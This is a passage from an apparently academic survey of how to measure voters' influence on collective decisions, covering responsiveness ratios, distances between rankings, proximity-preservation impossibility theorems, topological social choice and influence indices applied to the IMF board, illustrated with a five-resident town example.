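The ratio in the table is the part of the spending change that goes in the direction the resident wished, divided by the size of the change in wishes. The same council is fully responsive, half responsive or unresponsive to the same resident, depending on the direction in which the resident's wishes change. Napel and Widgrén say that the right direction depends on the application. They suggest equal steps on every issue if the issues are independent, but these are not, because they share a budget. A researcher could also measure the response to a general swing towards more liberal positions, or take the largest slope in any direction.

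Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam record all the responses in a matrix. In this example, a wish for an extra million for buses changes the bus and clinic budgets by 0.5 and −0.5, and a wish for an extra million for the clinic changes them by −0.5 and 0.5. To get a single number, they add up each budget's response to wishes about that same budget, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This sum equals the average ratio over all directions multiplied by the number of issues. They can calculate it without picking a direction, but it doesn't show that the council ignores any wish for more of both.

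### Slopes, averages and maximums

The derivative is a local slope, the effect of a very small change in preference. Real changes in preference are finite, so studies of the past measure an average ratio, the total change in the outcome divided by the total change in preference. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam show that, for one voter in a large electorate, this ratio is the average of the local slopes between the voter's old and new preferences.

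The local slope and the average ratio can differ greatly. In the vote on the bus budget, the voter who wants 10 million has a local slope of 0. If that voter came to want 26 million, the ideal budgets would be 20, 26 and 30 million, and the budget would rise from 20 to 26 million. The average ratio is 6/16, or 0.375, because only the last 6 million of the voter's 16 million change raised the budget, one for one.

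The voting rule was the same throughout, so the ratio changed only because the preference change was larger. This is a problem for comparing Easton and Weston, because the two councils might follow the same rule and differ only in where public opinion started and how far it moved.

Another option is to take the largest possible ratio of outcome change to preference change, called the Lipschitz constant, L. For the median rule, L is 1, since a voter can't move the budget further than their own ideal point has moved. In the agenda setter's game, L is at least 2.

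For the town's majority ranking, L is also 1 if we measure the residents' change by total swap distance and the town's by swap distance. The town can reverse a pair of projects only if at least one resident reverses it, so the town can't reverse more pairs than the residents do in total. The top swap reaches this limit.

L can be larger under the top-difference distance. Suppose that resident 5 ranked the projects park, stadium, clinic, buses, and that everyone else kept their original ranking. The clinic would still beat the buses by three votes to two, and the town's ranking would still be clinic, buses, park, stadium. If resident 5 then swapped the clinic and the buses at the bottom of their list, their ranking would change by 2. The town would swap the same projects at the top of its ranking, a change of 8. The ratio is 4 because the distance gives less weight to swaps lower in a ranking,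 while resident 5's vote between the two projects counts the same wherever they appear on the list.

In *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017), Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues study the most that exchanging two neighbouring candidates in one voter's ranking can change an elected committee. They measure the change by the number of members who lose their seats. If the rule gives points for places in each ranking and elects the candidates with the most points, one exchange can replace at most one member, so five exchanges can replace at most five. Under some other rules, including the single transferable vote, one exchange can replace the whole committee. For every standard rule in the study, the most that one exchange could replace was either one member or the whole committee.

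The answer can also depend on which changes count as a single step. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) studies elections in which voters choose a committee by approving as many candidates as they like. One rule, satisfaction approval voting, divides each voter's single point equally among the candidates they approve. Moving an approval from one candidate to another changes at most one committee member, but adding or removing an approval can change the whole committee because it changes the share that each of the voter's other approved candidates gets.

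### The smallest change that alters the outcome

One can measure the smallest change in preferences that would alter the outcome, rather than how much the outcome changes. Elkind and colleagues describe a voting rule that uses the Dodgson score, the smallest number of swaps of adjacent options in voters' rankings that would make an option a Condorcet winner. The option with the lowest score wins.

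In the town's original profile, the buses have a score of 1 because resident 1, 2 or 5 could swap them with the clinic. The park needs three residents to rank it above the clinic and three to rank it above the buses. Each swap can supply only one of these six preferences, so the park's score is 6.

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result, regardless of how much each ballot changes. The table gives both counts for each project, based on the changes needed for that project to beat all the others.

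| Project | Fewest exchanges of neighbours | Fewest residents who must change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 | 0 |
| Buses | 1 | 1 |
| Park | 6 | 3 |
| Stadium | 9 | 3 |

The stadium is further from winning than the park if we measure preference change by total swap distance, which counts exchanges. The two are equally far if we measure it by the number of people who changed, because in both cases three residents would have to change their ballots to put the project first.

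Margins of victory help decide when to audit an election, since a small margin means that a few faulty ballots could have decided it. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) derives a simple upper limit on a Condorcet winner's margin of victory from its closest contest. If the clinic beats the buses by 5,200 votes to 4,800, its lead is 400, and if 201 of its supporters swap the two projects in their rankings, it loses to the buses and is no longer the Condorcet winner.

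Other rules make the calculation much harder. *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) describes the single transferable vote as one of the hardest rules to calculate a margin for. Bredereck and colleagues prove that, even with only one seat to fill, deciding whether a single swap of adjacent candidates could change the result under this rule is NP-hard. Finding the Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard.

For ideal points, Napel and Widgrén report Braham's suggestion to measure a player's power by the inverse of the smallest change that would affect the outcome. When the ideal budgets are 10, 20 and 30 million, the voter who wants 10 million must raise this ideal by more than 10 million to affect the outcome, so their power is 1/10 per million. A voter who wanted 19 million instead would have a power of 1 per million. Braham's measure therefore distinguishes between these voters, although the local slope is 0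 for both.

Measuring the smallest change requires a distance between preferences but not between outcomes, because it only matters whether the outcome is the same. The measure therefore doesn't show how far the outcome would move. It also describes the most effective change, which may be very unlikely. Only three of the 15 possible swaps of adjacent options in the residents' rankings would alter the town's ranking, so a swap chosen at random would do so 20 percent of the time.

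Faliszewski and colleagues calculate probabilities of this kind for committee elections, to separate results that a few random changes could overturn from results that such changes probably would overturn. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) examines votes in which residents choose projects for their city to fund. It reports that some real funding decisions withstood a lot of random noise in the ballots, while a little noise could reverse others. None of the five properties of the votes that it tested seemed to clearly influence how much noise a decision could withstand.

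### The town's ratios

The town's responsiveness ratio is the distance between its old and new rankings, divided by the sum of the distances between each resident's old and new rankings. The table uses the same distance measure in the numerator and denominator.

| Change | Swap distance | Footrule distance | Top-difference distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8/22 = 0.36 |
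| Shared swap | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Top swap | 1/1 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

The town was most responsive in the top swap under all three distances. It was more responsive in the shared swap than in the reversal under the swap distance, but less responsive under the other two.

Using the average change per resident instead of the total multiplies every ratio by five, so their order stays the same. The shared swap now has a ratio of 1, so the town's ranking moved as far as its residents' rankings did on average. In a town of 5,000, the shared swap would still have a ratio of 1 based on the average, but only 0.0002 based on the total.

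### When a verdict survives a change of distance

Some verdicts about influence hold under any reasonable distance, and there is a simple test for them. Let d and d′ be two ways of measuring the size of a preference change, and suppose that for every change

d ≤ d′ ≤ c·d

where c is a fixed number. If the outcome changes by o, the two ratios are r = o/d and r′ = o/d′, so r′ lies between r/c and r. Now compare two changes, and suppose that the first has a ratio more than c times as large as the second, or r₁ > c·r₂. Then

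r₁′ ≥ r₁/c > r₂ ≥ r₂′

so the first ratio is still larger under the other distance. Switching between the two distances can't reverse a gap larger than c.

For the swap and footrule distances, c is 2 by the Diaconis–Graham inequality. If the inequality holds for each person's change, it also holds for the total over a population. To apply the test, we keep the swap distance for the town's own ranking and change only the distance for the residents. Under the swap distance, the top swap's ratio is six times the reversal's, so switching to the footrule can't change their order. The footrule ratios are 0.5 for the top swap and 0.125 for the reversal. The shared swap's ratio is only 1.2 times the reversal's under the swap distance, so the test doesn't guarantee that their order stays the same. It does change under the footrule, which gives 0.1 for the shared swap and 0.125 for the reversal.

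*A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) calls two measures equivalent if they lie within small constant multiples of each other. For a study of influence, that is enough only when the ratios differ by more than the constant. Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, prove that the limits still hold when people rank only some of the options, if the unranked options count as tied for last place. A researcher whose survey asked people for only their top three projects can therefore apply the same test with the same factor of 2.

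With four options, the top-difference distance is always between two and eight times the swap distance, so c is 4. The verdict on the top swap and the reversal also passes this test. With ten options, c is 256, and very few gaps are that large.

If the researcher also changes the distance between outcomes, the two factors multiply. Using the footrule for both the residents and the town requires a gap larger than 2 × 2 = 4, which the top swap and the reversal have. Using the top-difference distance for both requires a gap larger than 16, which they don't have. The verdict in the table still didn't change, because a gap that large is needed only in the worst case.

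Switching measures can erase a gap of exactly c between two ratios. The swap distance for one resident's change is between 1 and 6, so c is 6 when a researcher switches from counting exchanges to counting the people who changed. The top swap's ratio was six times the reversal's when we counted exchanges, but both ratios are 1 when we count people.

The test can also replace some comparisons between people. Suppose a researcher doesn't know how much stronger one person's change of mind is than another's, but is confident that no change counts for more than three times another of the same measured size. If two ratios differ by more than a factor of three, the larger one will still be larger after correcting for strength. Gilens's slope for richer Americans is only about 1.6 times the slope for poorer Americans, so the conclusion that policy is more responsive to the rich fails if a typical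 change of mind among the poor is less than 63 percent as strong as one among the rich. The ratios for Easton and Weston differ by a factor of 30, so it would take a much larger difference in strength to reverse that conclusion.

### The outcome needs a distance too

The numerator raises the same problem as the denominator. The town's ranking changed by one pair in each of the three cases, but residents may care more about what the council builds than about the ranking. Suppose the council funds the highest-ranked projects until the money runs out, and the outcome distance is the number of funded projects replaced by others. The table gives this number divided by the total swap distance.

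| Projects the council can afford | Reversal | Shared swap | Top swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the council has money for two projects, it builds the clinic and the buses regardless of which ranks first, so none of the changes has any effect. If it has money for three, only the shared swap has an effect, replacing the park with the stadium. Whether the residents appear to have influence therefore depends on the council's budget as well as on the distance between preferences.

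Many studies give every change of outcome the same size. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) counts 1 if a member's change of preferences alters the committee's decision and 0 if it doesn't, then averages over random redraws of the preferences. This 0-or-1 score is itself a distance between outcomes, and under it, replacing the best candidate with one almost as good counts as much as replacing them with the worst.

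Napel and Widgrén suggest replacing the change in the outcome with the change in each player's utility, to reflect how much people care about the outcome. In their example, a person who alone decides whether to pardon a convict might not care about the decision, while it is all-important to somebody else. Each player's power then becomes a list of numbers, one for the effect on each person's utility. Adding up these numbers would require comparing utilities between people.

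A ratio of two distances also leaves out direction, because unlike a derivative it can't be negative. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe elections in which the outcome moves in the opposite direction from the change in opinion that caused it, which they call negative representation. Suppose that people who are far from both candidates tend not to vote. If some left-wing voters move further left, they may stop voting for the centre-left candidate, and the candidate on the right becomes more likely to win. The ratio would be positive here, as it is for ordinary influence, so a researcher also has to check whether the outcome moved towards the voters' new preferences or away from them.

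## Whether smaller changes in preference can always have smaller effects

In the town, the smaller of two changes sometimes has the larger effect. The top swap has a total swap distance of 1 and changes the town's ranking, while the trade has a total swap distance of 2 and leaves the ranking the same.

This looks like a defect that a better voting rule could avoid. In 1987 the economist Nick Baigent introduced a condition that forbids it, called proximity preservation: if one change in preferences is smaller than another from the same starting profile, it must not move the outcome further. In symbols,

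D(x, y) < D(x, z) implies δ(F(x), F(y)) ≤ δ(F(x), F(z))

Here x is the starting profile, y and z are two profiles that could follow it, and F gives the outcome for each profile. D is the distance between profiles and δ the distance between outcomes.

Baigent calculated D by adding up the distances for each person. He proved that a rule can't satisfy proximity preservation if it is also anonymous and respects unanimity. A rule is anonymous if the outcome stays the same when people exchange rankings, and it respects unanimity if a ranking held by everyone becomes the group's ranking. The town's majority vote meets both conditions, so it must sometimes violate proximity preservation.

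### A proof with the town

Eckert and Lane proved a stronger result. They replaced respect for unanimity with a much weaker condition, that at least two profiles lead to different outcomes. Even this is too much to ask of a rule that treats people alike and preserves proximity. The proof works as follows in the town:

1. In both the top swap and the trade, resident 5 exchanges the clinic and the buses. In the trade, resident 3 changes too. The trade is therefore larger for one resident and smaller for nobody, which makes it the larger change under the dominance order.
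2. The rule treats people alike, so the trade can't alter the outcome.
3. The top swap is smaller than the trade, so it can't move the outcome further than the trade did. The outcome must stay the same after the top swap.
4. The same argument applies whenever one resident adopts a ranking that another resident already holds, because the two could have traded rankings instead.
5. The reversal gives resident 5 a ranking that nobody else holds. But if resident 5 went back, this would mean adopting resident 1's ranking, which can't alter the outcome. The outcome must therefore be the same before and after the reversal.
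6. If a resident goes from one ranking that nobody else holds to another, they can do it in two stages, by first adopting resident 1's ranking and then leaving it. Neither stage alters the outcome.
7. Changing one resident at a time can turn any profile into any other, so every profile has the same outcome.

The only rule left is a constant one, which gives nobody any influence. Even if every resident came to rank the stadium first, the town would build whatever it would have built before.

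The proof works for any measure of a single person's change that counts every change as larger than no change. It therefore holds for the top-difference distance or a utility distance as well as for the swap distance. The outcome can be a ranking, a winner or a budget.

### Changing how the population's change is measured

Step 1 depends on how the residents' changes combine. If the size of the town's change is the largest change by any one resident, the trade and the top swap both have size 1, and the proof fails. Under this measure, every change on a question with only two options has size 1, so every voting rule preserves proximity. But that is only because the measure gives the same size to one person changing their mind as to a million people doing so.

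An anonymous distance, which ignores who holds which ranking, is a better way to avoid step 1. It gives the trade a size of 0, so it is no longer larger than the top swap. It also removes an inconsistency in Baigent's theorem, which requires the rule to be anonymous but uses a distance that isn't.

Eckert (2004), in *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, reformulated the condition to respect anonymity but still found a conflict, because the new condition is inconsistent with a very weak guarantee that others can compensate for a pivotal change, in which one person alters the outcome. Eckert and Klamler define a guarantee of this kind in *A problem with strategy-proofness for abstract aggregation rules with metrically consistent preferences*. It requires at least one case where, after a pivotal change, the outcome would move back toward where it was if everyone else changed their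 preferences too.

A vote between two options shows why an anonymous distance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the town votes only on the clinic and the buses, and the clinic leads 3–2. If one clinic supporter changes sides, the buses win. If both bus supporters change sides, the clinic still wins, 5–0. The anonymous distances are 1 and 2, so the smaller change has the larger effect.

With four or more voters, every rule that chooses between two options by counting votes has this problem, unless it always picks the same option. Suppose the winner changes when support for the clinic goes from k votes to k + 1. With at least four voters, some vote count m differs from both k and k + 1 by at least two. Since there are only two options, the winner at m must match the winner at k or at k + 1. Starting from whichever count it matches, a change of one vote alters the result, but the larger change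 to m doesn't.

With three voters, majority rule does preserve proximity under an anonymous distance. From 2–1, for example, shifting the count by one vote may or may not change the result, but shifting it by two always does. This is consistent with Eckert's result if compensation has the later definition. Whenever one of three voters decides the result, the other two disagree, and they would still disagree if both changed sides.

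### Rules that don't treat people alike

Dropping anonymity doesn't remove the conflict either. *Abstract Aggregations and Proximity Preservation* (Baigent and Eckert, 2004) replaces anonymity with a no-veto property, in the spirit of ruling out dictators, and reaches another impossibility result.

Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, makes an even weaker assumption, that every possible group ranking results from some unanimous profile. A rule that reversed every unanimous ranking would satisfy it. Huang proves that no rule that meets this assumption preserves proximity when there are three or more people and distances are summed across them.

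Even dictatorships fail this requirement. If the council always follows resident 5, then resident 5's top swap changes the council's ranking. If residents 1 and 2 each swap the clinic and the buses instead, the total change in preferences is twice as large, but the council's ranking stays the same.

Huang's proof starts with a town where all five residents hold a ranking A and changes them one at a time until all hold a ranking B. Suppose that two hold A and three hold B. By assumption, some unanimous town, where everyone holds a ranking C, has the same outcome as this mixed town. Going from the mixed town to the unanimous one is a change of

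2·d(A, C) + 3·d(B, C)

which is at least 2·d(A, B) by the triangle inequality. That is more than d(A, B), the size of one resident's switch between A and B. The larger change doesn't alter the outcome, so the switch can't either. The same argument at each stage shows that the towns that unanimously hold A and B have the same outcome. But A and B could be any two rankings, so every unanimous town has the same outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

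Huang also points out that Baigent's original proof seems to fail when the number of people is odd, and that his own proof fills this gap. Huang's proof has a smaller gap. When only one person still holds A, the ranking C could be B itself. The two changes would then be equally large, so comparing them would prove nothing. With four or more people, the other stages of the proof are enough without this comparison. With three, the proof needs one more comparison, but the theorem still holds.

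### Whether the condition is reasonable

Huang concludes that the condition is at fault. It implies that if two different profiles lead to the same outcome, so does every profile that is closer to the first than the second is. Some profiles must share an outcome, since the town has millions of profiles but only 24 possible rankings. The set of profiles that share an outcome then tends to grow until it includes every profile.

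On continuous scales, such as budgets, the condition is even stricter. Huang considers preferences and outcomes that each form a space with a shortest route between any two points. He proves that if a rule preserves proximity and can produce every outcome, the outcome must move by a fixed multiple of the preference change, so the responsiveness ratio is the same for every change. He also proves that only a constant rule can have a fixed ratio when outcomes have fewer dimensions than profiles, as when a council sets one budget based on three voters' ideal budgets.

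A good rule should sometimes let a large change in preferences have a small effect. Suppose that three voters want budgets of 10, 20 and 30 million and the council adopts the average, 20 million. If the first voter comes to want 5 million more and the third 5 million less, the total change is 10 million and the budget stays at 20 million. If instead only the first voter changes, wanting 1 million more, the budget rises by a third of a million. Few people would object to letting opposite changes cancel out.

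Huang suggests a weaker condition that doesn't require adding up changes across people. If every person's preferences change more in one case than in another, the outcome must move at least as far in the first case. He calls this version "much weaker but clearly rational", but averaging violates it too. Suppose the first of three voters comes to want a budget 2 million higher, the second 1 million higher and the third 3 million lower. The budget doesn't move. If only the first voter had changed, and wanted just 1 million more, every voter would have changed less, but the budget would have risen.

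Another condition based on distance has a similar problem. In *The proximity condition*, Duddy and Piggins (2012) study the requirement that if everyone else moves closer to one person's opinion, the group's choice shouldn't move further from it. They prove that, for three or more people combining numbers, only dictatorships meet this condition, assuming that the choice of unit and zero point doesn't matter. Averaging also fails it. If the voters who want 10 and 30 million come to want 11 and 21, both are closer to the middle voter's 20, but the average falls from 20 million to about 17.3, which is further away. Duddy and Piggins conclude that the condition may be unattractive, or that the intuition behind it may need a different formulation.

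Both conditions ignore the direction of a change. Averaging does behave as one would hope when all the changes are in the same direction. If no voter wants less than before, and every voter's ideal rises at least as much in one change as in another, then the average also rises at least as much. The same is true of the median.

### Small changes and sudden jumps

Baigent's theorem resembles an earlier result about continuous preferences. Chichilnisky (1982), in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, proved that no continuous rule for smooth preferences can both treat people alike and respect unanimity. A rule is continuous if the change in the outcome can be kept as small as one likes by keeping the change in preferences small enough.

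The result holds even for linear preferences, where a person always wants to move in the same direction, however much the town already spends. Suppose 0 degrees means more money for buses and 90 degrees means more for the clinic. Each resident's preference is then a point on a circle. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, gives the example of averaging the angles, which treats people alike and respects unanimity. If one resident is at 10 degrees and another at 359, both mostly want more for buses, but the average is 184.5 degrees, which means less for buses. If the second resident turns by one degree, from 359 to 0, the average becomes 5 degrees, almost the opposite direction.

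The difficulty arises because the circle has a hole. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, prove that suitable rules exist exactly when the set of possible preferences is contractible, which roughly means that it has no holes. If all the residents want more for both projects, their angles lie between 0 and 90 degrees. This quarter of the circle is contractible, and Lauwers notes that taking the median angle then works.

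The standardised utility vectors of Durand and colleagues lie on a sphere, which isn't contractible, so the impossibility applies to them too. For example, averaging two opposite vectors gives complete indifference, which isn't a point on the sphere.

*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) extends the approach to rankings with ties. It requires the rule to be face-monotonic instead of continuous, meaning that if people replace some of their strict preferences with ties, the group's ranking may change only by replacing strict preferences with ties. With four options, the possible rankings, excluding complete indifference, fit together into a sphere. Fang's theorem therefore implies that if residents may hold any of these rankings, no face-monotonic rule for the town's four projects can treat people alike and respect unanimity. Such rules exist for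 some restricted sets of rankings, including those where the best and worst options are fixed.

Whether a rule is continuous depends on which preferences count as close to each other, and people disagree about this. Lauwers points out that if all different preferences count as separate, every rule is continuous, so requiring continuity rules out nothing. It is natural to treat rankings without ties this way, which is why Baigent used distances between them instead.

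Chen and Huang (2017), in *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives*, show that the answer can depend heavily on how ties are treated. They study an infinite list of separate options and count a tie in the group's ranking as close to either strict order, so a group can go from preferring one option to preferring another through a tie without a jump. With this definition, continuous rules that treat people alike and respect unanimity do exist.

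### Uneven ratios under a fair rule

Under the swap distance, the town's responsiveness ratio was 1 for the top swap and 0.17 for the reversal, although the residents had the same votes and the same majority rule in both cases. Such a drop from one period to the next wouldn't by itself show that the residents had lost influence. A constant ratio wouldn't show that they had kept it either, because a council that ignored everyone would have a ratio of 0 for every change.

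The effects of small changes in preference can be limited despite the impossibility theorems. The town's ratio, for example, can't exceed 1 under the swap distance. But a low ratio can still be a sign of a problem. In the original profile, resident 1 can put the buses first in the town's ranking by exchanging the clinic and the buses. If the council began to follow resident 5 in secret, the same exchange would have no effect. Since the profile and the exchange are the same in both cases, only a change in how the council decides can explain the difference.

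Averaging over many changes can hide this loss. Under majority voting, three of the 15 possible exchanges of neighbouring projects alter the town's ranking, one each by residents 1, 2 and 5. If the council follows resident 5, three of the 15 also alter it, but all three are by resident 5. The average ratio is 0.2 in both cases. Averaging separately for each resident shows the difference. Under majority voting, the averages are 1/3 for residents 1, 2 and 5 and 0 for the others. When the council follows resident 5, the average is 1 for resident 5 and 0 for everyone else.

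## Measures of influence without a preference distance

Averaging the effects of exchanges separately for each resident revealed the council that secretly followed resident 5. But those averages covered only exchanges of neighbouring projects, so they still relied on the swap distance to define which changes were small. Some measures of influence don't use a preference distance at all.

These measures leave out how far a resident's ranking must change to alter the result, as the town example shows. Suppose the council builds whichever project wins the residents' vote. In the original profile, resident 5 ranks the projects clinic, buses, park, stadium. Now suppose resident 5 had instead ranked them clinic, park, stadium, buses, with everyone else's ranking unchanged. The clinic beats the buses 3–2 in both cases, and resident 5 could make the buses win by ranking them above the clinic. That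 takes one exchange of neighbours if the buses are second in resident 5's ranking, but three if they are last.

### Redrawing a ranking at random

In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel give one committee member a random different ranking, keep everyone else's the same, and check whether the decision changes. Member i's influence is the share of cases in which it does:

Îᵢ = Σ Δ / ((m!)ⁿ × (m! − 1))

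Here m is the number of options and n is the number of members. The sum covers every possible profile and every other ranking that member i could have in it. Δ is 1 if switching to that other ranking changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the number of cases, so Îᵢ is a probability.

Even a dictator scores less than 1 on this formula, because a dictator who reorders only the lower options still gets the same favourite. With four options, 18 of the 23 other rankings have a different favourite, so a dictator scores 0.78. To correct for this, Kurz, Mayer and Napel divide by the dictator's score:

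Iᵢ = Îᵢ ÷ ((m! − (m − 1)!) / (m! − 1))

A dictator then scores 1, and a member whose preferences never matter scores 0. A score of 0.5 means the decision is on average half as sensitive to the member's preferences as it would be if that member held all the votes.

Groups with equal influence in a yes-or-no vote can differ on this measure when there are more candidates. Suppose a committee has three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes. With two candidates, any two groups can outvote the third, so all three have the same influence, 0.5. The table gives their influence with three candidates.

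| Voting rule | Group with 6 votes | Group with 5 votes | Group with 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places wins | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Runoff between the top two | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Borda rule | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Most pairwise wins (Copeland rule) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Kurz, Mayer and Napel also applied the measure to the International Monetary Fund, whose 24-member Executive Board elects the Managing Director from a shortlist of up to three candidates. Members have different numbers of votes, and a reform that took effect in 2016 moved votes towards emerging economies. The IMF had not defined a "majority" for three candidates, so Kurz, Mayer and Napel tried three rules. They estimated the scores by simulation because the board has more than 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible preference profiles.

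| Member | Share of votes (percent) | Most first places | Runoff | Most pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.72 → 16.47 | 0.713 → 0.703 | 0.674 → 0.665 | 0.688 → 0.679 |
| China | 3.80 → 6.07 | 0.122 → 0.197 | 0.140 → 0.221 | 0.134 → 0.214 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.80 → 2.01 | 0.090 → 0.065 | 0.105 → 0.077 | 0.099 → 0.072 |

China's influence rose by about 60 percent under every rule, and Saudi Arabia's fell by about 27 percent. After the reform, the United States had 2.7 times China's votes but 3.0 to 3.6 times its influence. The United States did best under the rule that elects the candidate with the most first places, and every other member did worst under that rule.

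These scores compare the influence that votes and rules give members before their preferences are known. They assume that all preference profiles are equally likely, which Kurz, Mayer and Napel acknowledge has limited empirical support. Allies often want the same candidate, so a member's influence over a particular election could be very different from what its score suggests.

### A random redraw still implies a size

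A random redraw gives every change of ranking the same weight. The score is therefore a responsiveness ratio based on the metric that sets the distance between any two different rankings to 1, so swapping the bottom two options counts as much as reversing the whole ranking.

The table applies the redraw to resident 5 and sorts the 23 other rankings by their swap distance from resident 5's initial ranking. The last two columns show how many of these rankings would make the buses win.

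| Exchanges of neighbours | Rankings at that distance | Buses win, if resident 5 had them second | Buses win, if resident 5 had them last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 12 | 12 |

In both cases, 12 of the 23 redraws change the result, so resident 5 scores 12/23, or 0.67 after the correction for a dictator. If we divide each effect by the swap distance before averaging, resident 5 scores 0.19 when the buses are second and 0.13 when they are last.

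Two imaginary councils show the problem more clearly. The first changes its choice only if resident 5 reverses the whole ranking, and the second only if resident 5 swaps the clinic and the buses and changes nothing else. Each responds to one of the 23 changes, so they have the same score, even though the first change is a complete reversal and the second is slight.

Fifteen of the 23 redraws reverse at least three of the six pairs, and the average redraw reverses 3.1. The score therefore mostly reflects how a system responds when people reverse about half of their pairwise preferences, which is rare from one year to the next.

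Kurz, Mayer and Napel say that allowing only neighbouring rankings would not change their qualitative findings about the IMF. Under this restriction, resident 5's score before the correction would be 1/3 with the buses second and 0 with them last. The IMF findings are probably less sensitive to the restriction because each member's score is an average over all profiles, including some where a slight shift matters and others where only a large one does. The restriction is also a judgement about size, since it gives every larger change a weight of zero.

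### The outcomes within a person's reach

One could instead ask what a person could bring about. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, call the answer the person's menu, which is the set of outcomes that would occur as that person's preferences varied while everyone else's stayed the same. In symbols,

Mᵢ = {φ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) : Rᵢ any possible preference of person i}

where φ is the decision rule and R₋ᵢ is everyone else's preferences. In the town, the menu of residents 1, 2 and 5 is the clinic and the buses. The menu of residents 3 and 4 contains only the clinic, which wins whatever either of them wants.

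A person's menu here depends on what everyone else wants, whereas the menus in the top-difference distance are sets of options that someone offers a person. In a yes-or-no vote, the menu has two outcomes if the person's vote is decisive and one if it isn't, so its average size is 1 plus the probability of being decisive.

Basteck and Lojkine also separate a person's influence over their own situation, which they call freedom, from power over others. In one example, three people take turns picking one of three objects, a, b and c, and the two who pick later both prefer a to b and b to c. The first person can take any object, so their menu for themselves has three outcomes. Their menu for the second person has only two, because the second person gets b if the first takes a, and gets a otherwise.

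A menu only makes sense as a measure of influence if the person gets their favourite outcome from it. Basteck and Lojkine therefore consider only strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that one such rule always gives a person at least as good an outcome as another exactly when the person's menu under the first rule always contains everything on their menu under the second. The proof assumes that any outcome could be the person's favourite. The approach doesn't cover most voting rules for three or more options, including the Borda rule, because they are not strategy-proof.

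The median rule is strategy-proof for voters with ideal points. If the ideal budgets are 10, 20 and 30 million, the voter who wants 10 million has a menu of every budget from 20 to 30 million. This voter has no influence under Napel and Widgrén's ratio for very small changes, but the menu shows that a large enough change in the voter's ideal budget would alter the chosen budget, and could only raise it.

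If the same voter wanted 19 million, the menu would still be 20 to 30 million. A person's menu can't depend on their own preferences, because its definition covers every preference they could have. It therefore gives no information about how far the person is from changing the result. Resident 5's menu is likewise the same whether they rank the buses second or last.

The same problem arises if we extend the idea to a whole society by varying everyone's preferences at once. Suppose one council chooses the buses if at least three of the five residents prefer them to the clinic, and another only if all five do. Under both councils, the residents together could bring about either project, so their joint menu is the same. But starting from the 3–2 vote for the clinic, only one resident has to change their mind for the first council to choose the buses, while three have to for the second.

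Comparing menus can also require judgements about size. A menu that contains everything on another and more clearly offers more choice, but this doesn't settle how a menu of clinic and buses compares with a menu of park and stadium. Basteck and Lojkine suggest counting the outcomes on each. Listing three possible sites for the stadium separately would then add two outcomes to any menu that included it. They treat outcomes as the same if the person would be indifferent between them under every possible preference, but this doesn't help if the person could slightly prefer one site.

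### Borrowing other people's preferences

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, avoid having to choose which imaginary preferences to consider by using the ones that the other players already have. They replace a player's preferences with those of each other player in turn and see how the outcome changes. The player's power is

ρ = average of (v − v′) / (w − w′)

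All four terms are utilities according to the player's actual preferences:

- v is the utility of the actual outcome.
- v′ is the utility of the outcome if this player had the other player's preferences.
- w is the utility of the outcome if everyone had this player's actual preferences.
- w′ is the utility of the outcome if everyone had the other player's preferences.

The numerator is the effect of the change when one player makes it, and the denominator is its effect when that player's wishes decide everything. Rescaling the player's utilities doesn't change the ratio, so the scores don't require comparing one person's utilities with another's.

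Görlach and Motz criticise measures based on very small changes. In their example, rescaled here to bus budgets, one negotiator wants 10 million and makes a single offer to another, who wants 20 million. If they don't agree, the budget will be 25 million. The second negotiator will accept anything from 15 million up, so the first offers 15 million. The offer would be the same if the first negotiator came to want 11 million, so a measure based on that change would be zero. But if the first negotiator came to want 20 million, the budget would be 20 million, which is 5 million worse than 15 million by the first negotiator's original preferences. If both had wanted 10 million at first and then both wanted 20 million, the loss would have been 10 million. The first negotiator's power is the ratio of these losses, 0.5.

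The score can also be negative, unlike a ratio of two distances. In another example, three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 negotiate over a point between 0 and 1. The first player makes an offer to the second. If the second refuses, the second and third bargain with each other and settle on 0.75. The second therefore accepts an offer as low as 0.25, so the first offers 0.25. If the third player had wanted 0.5, the outcome would have been 0.5, which is closer to the 1 that the third player actually wants. The players' scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25, and the third is negative because that player's demands lead to a worse result for that player.

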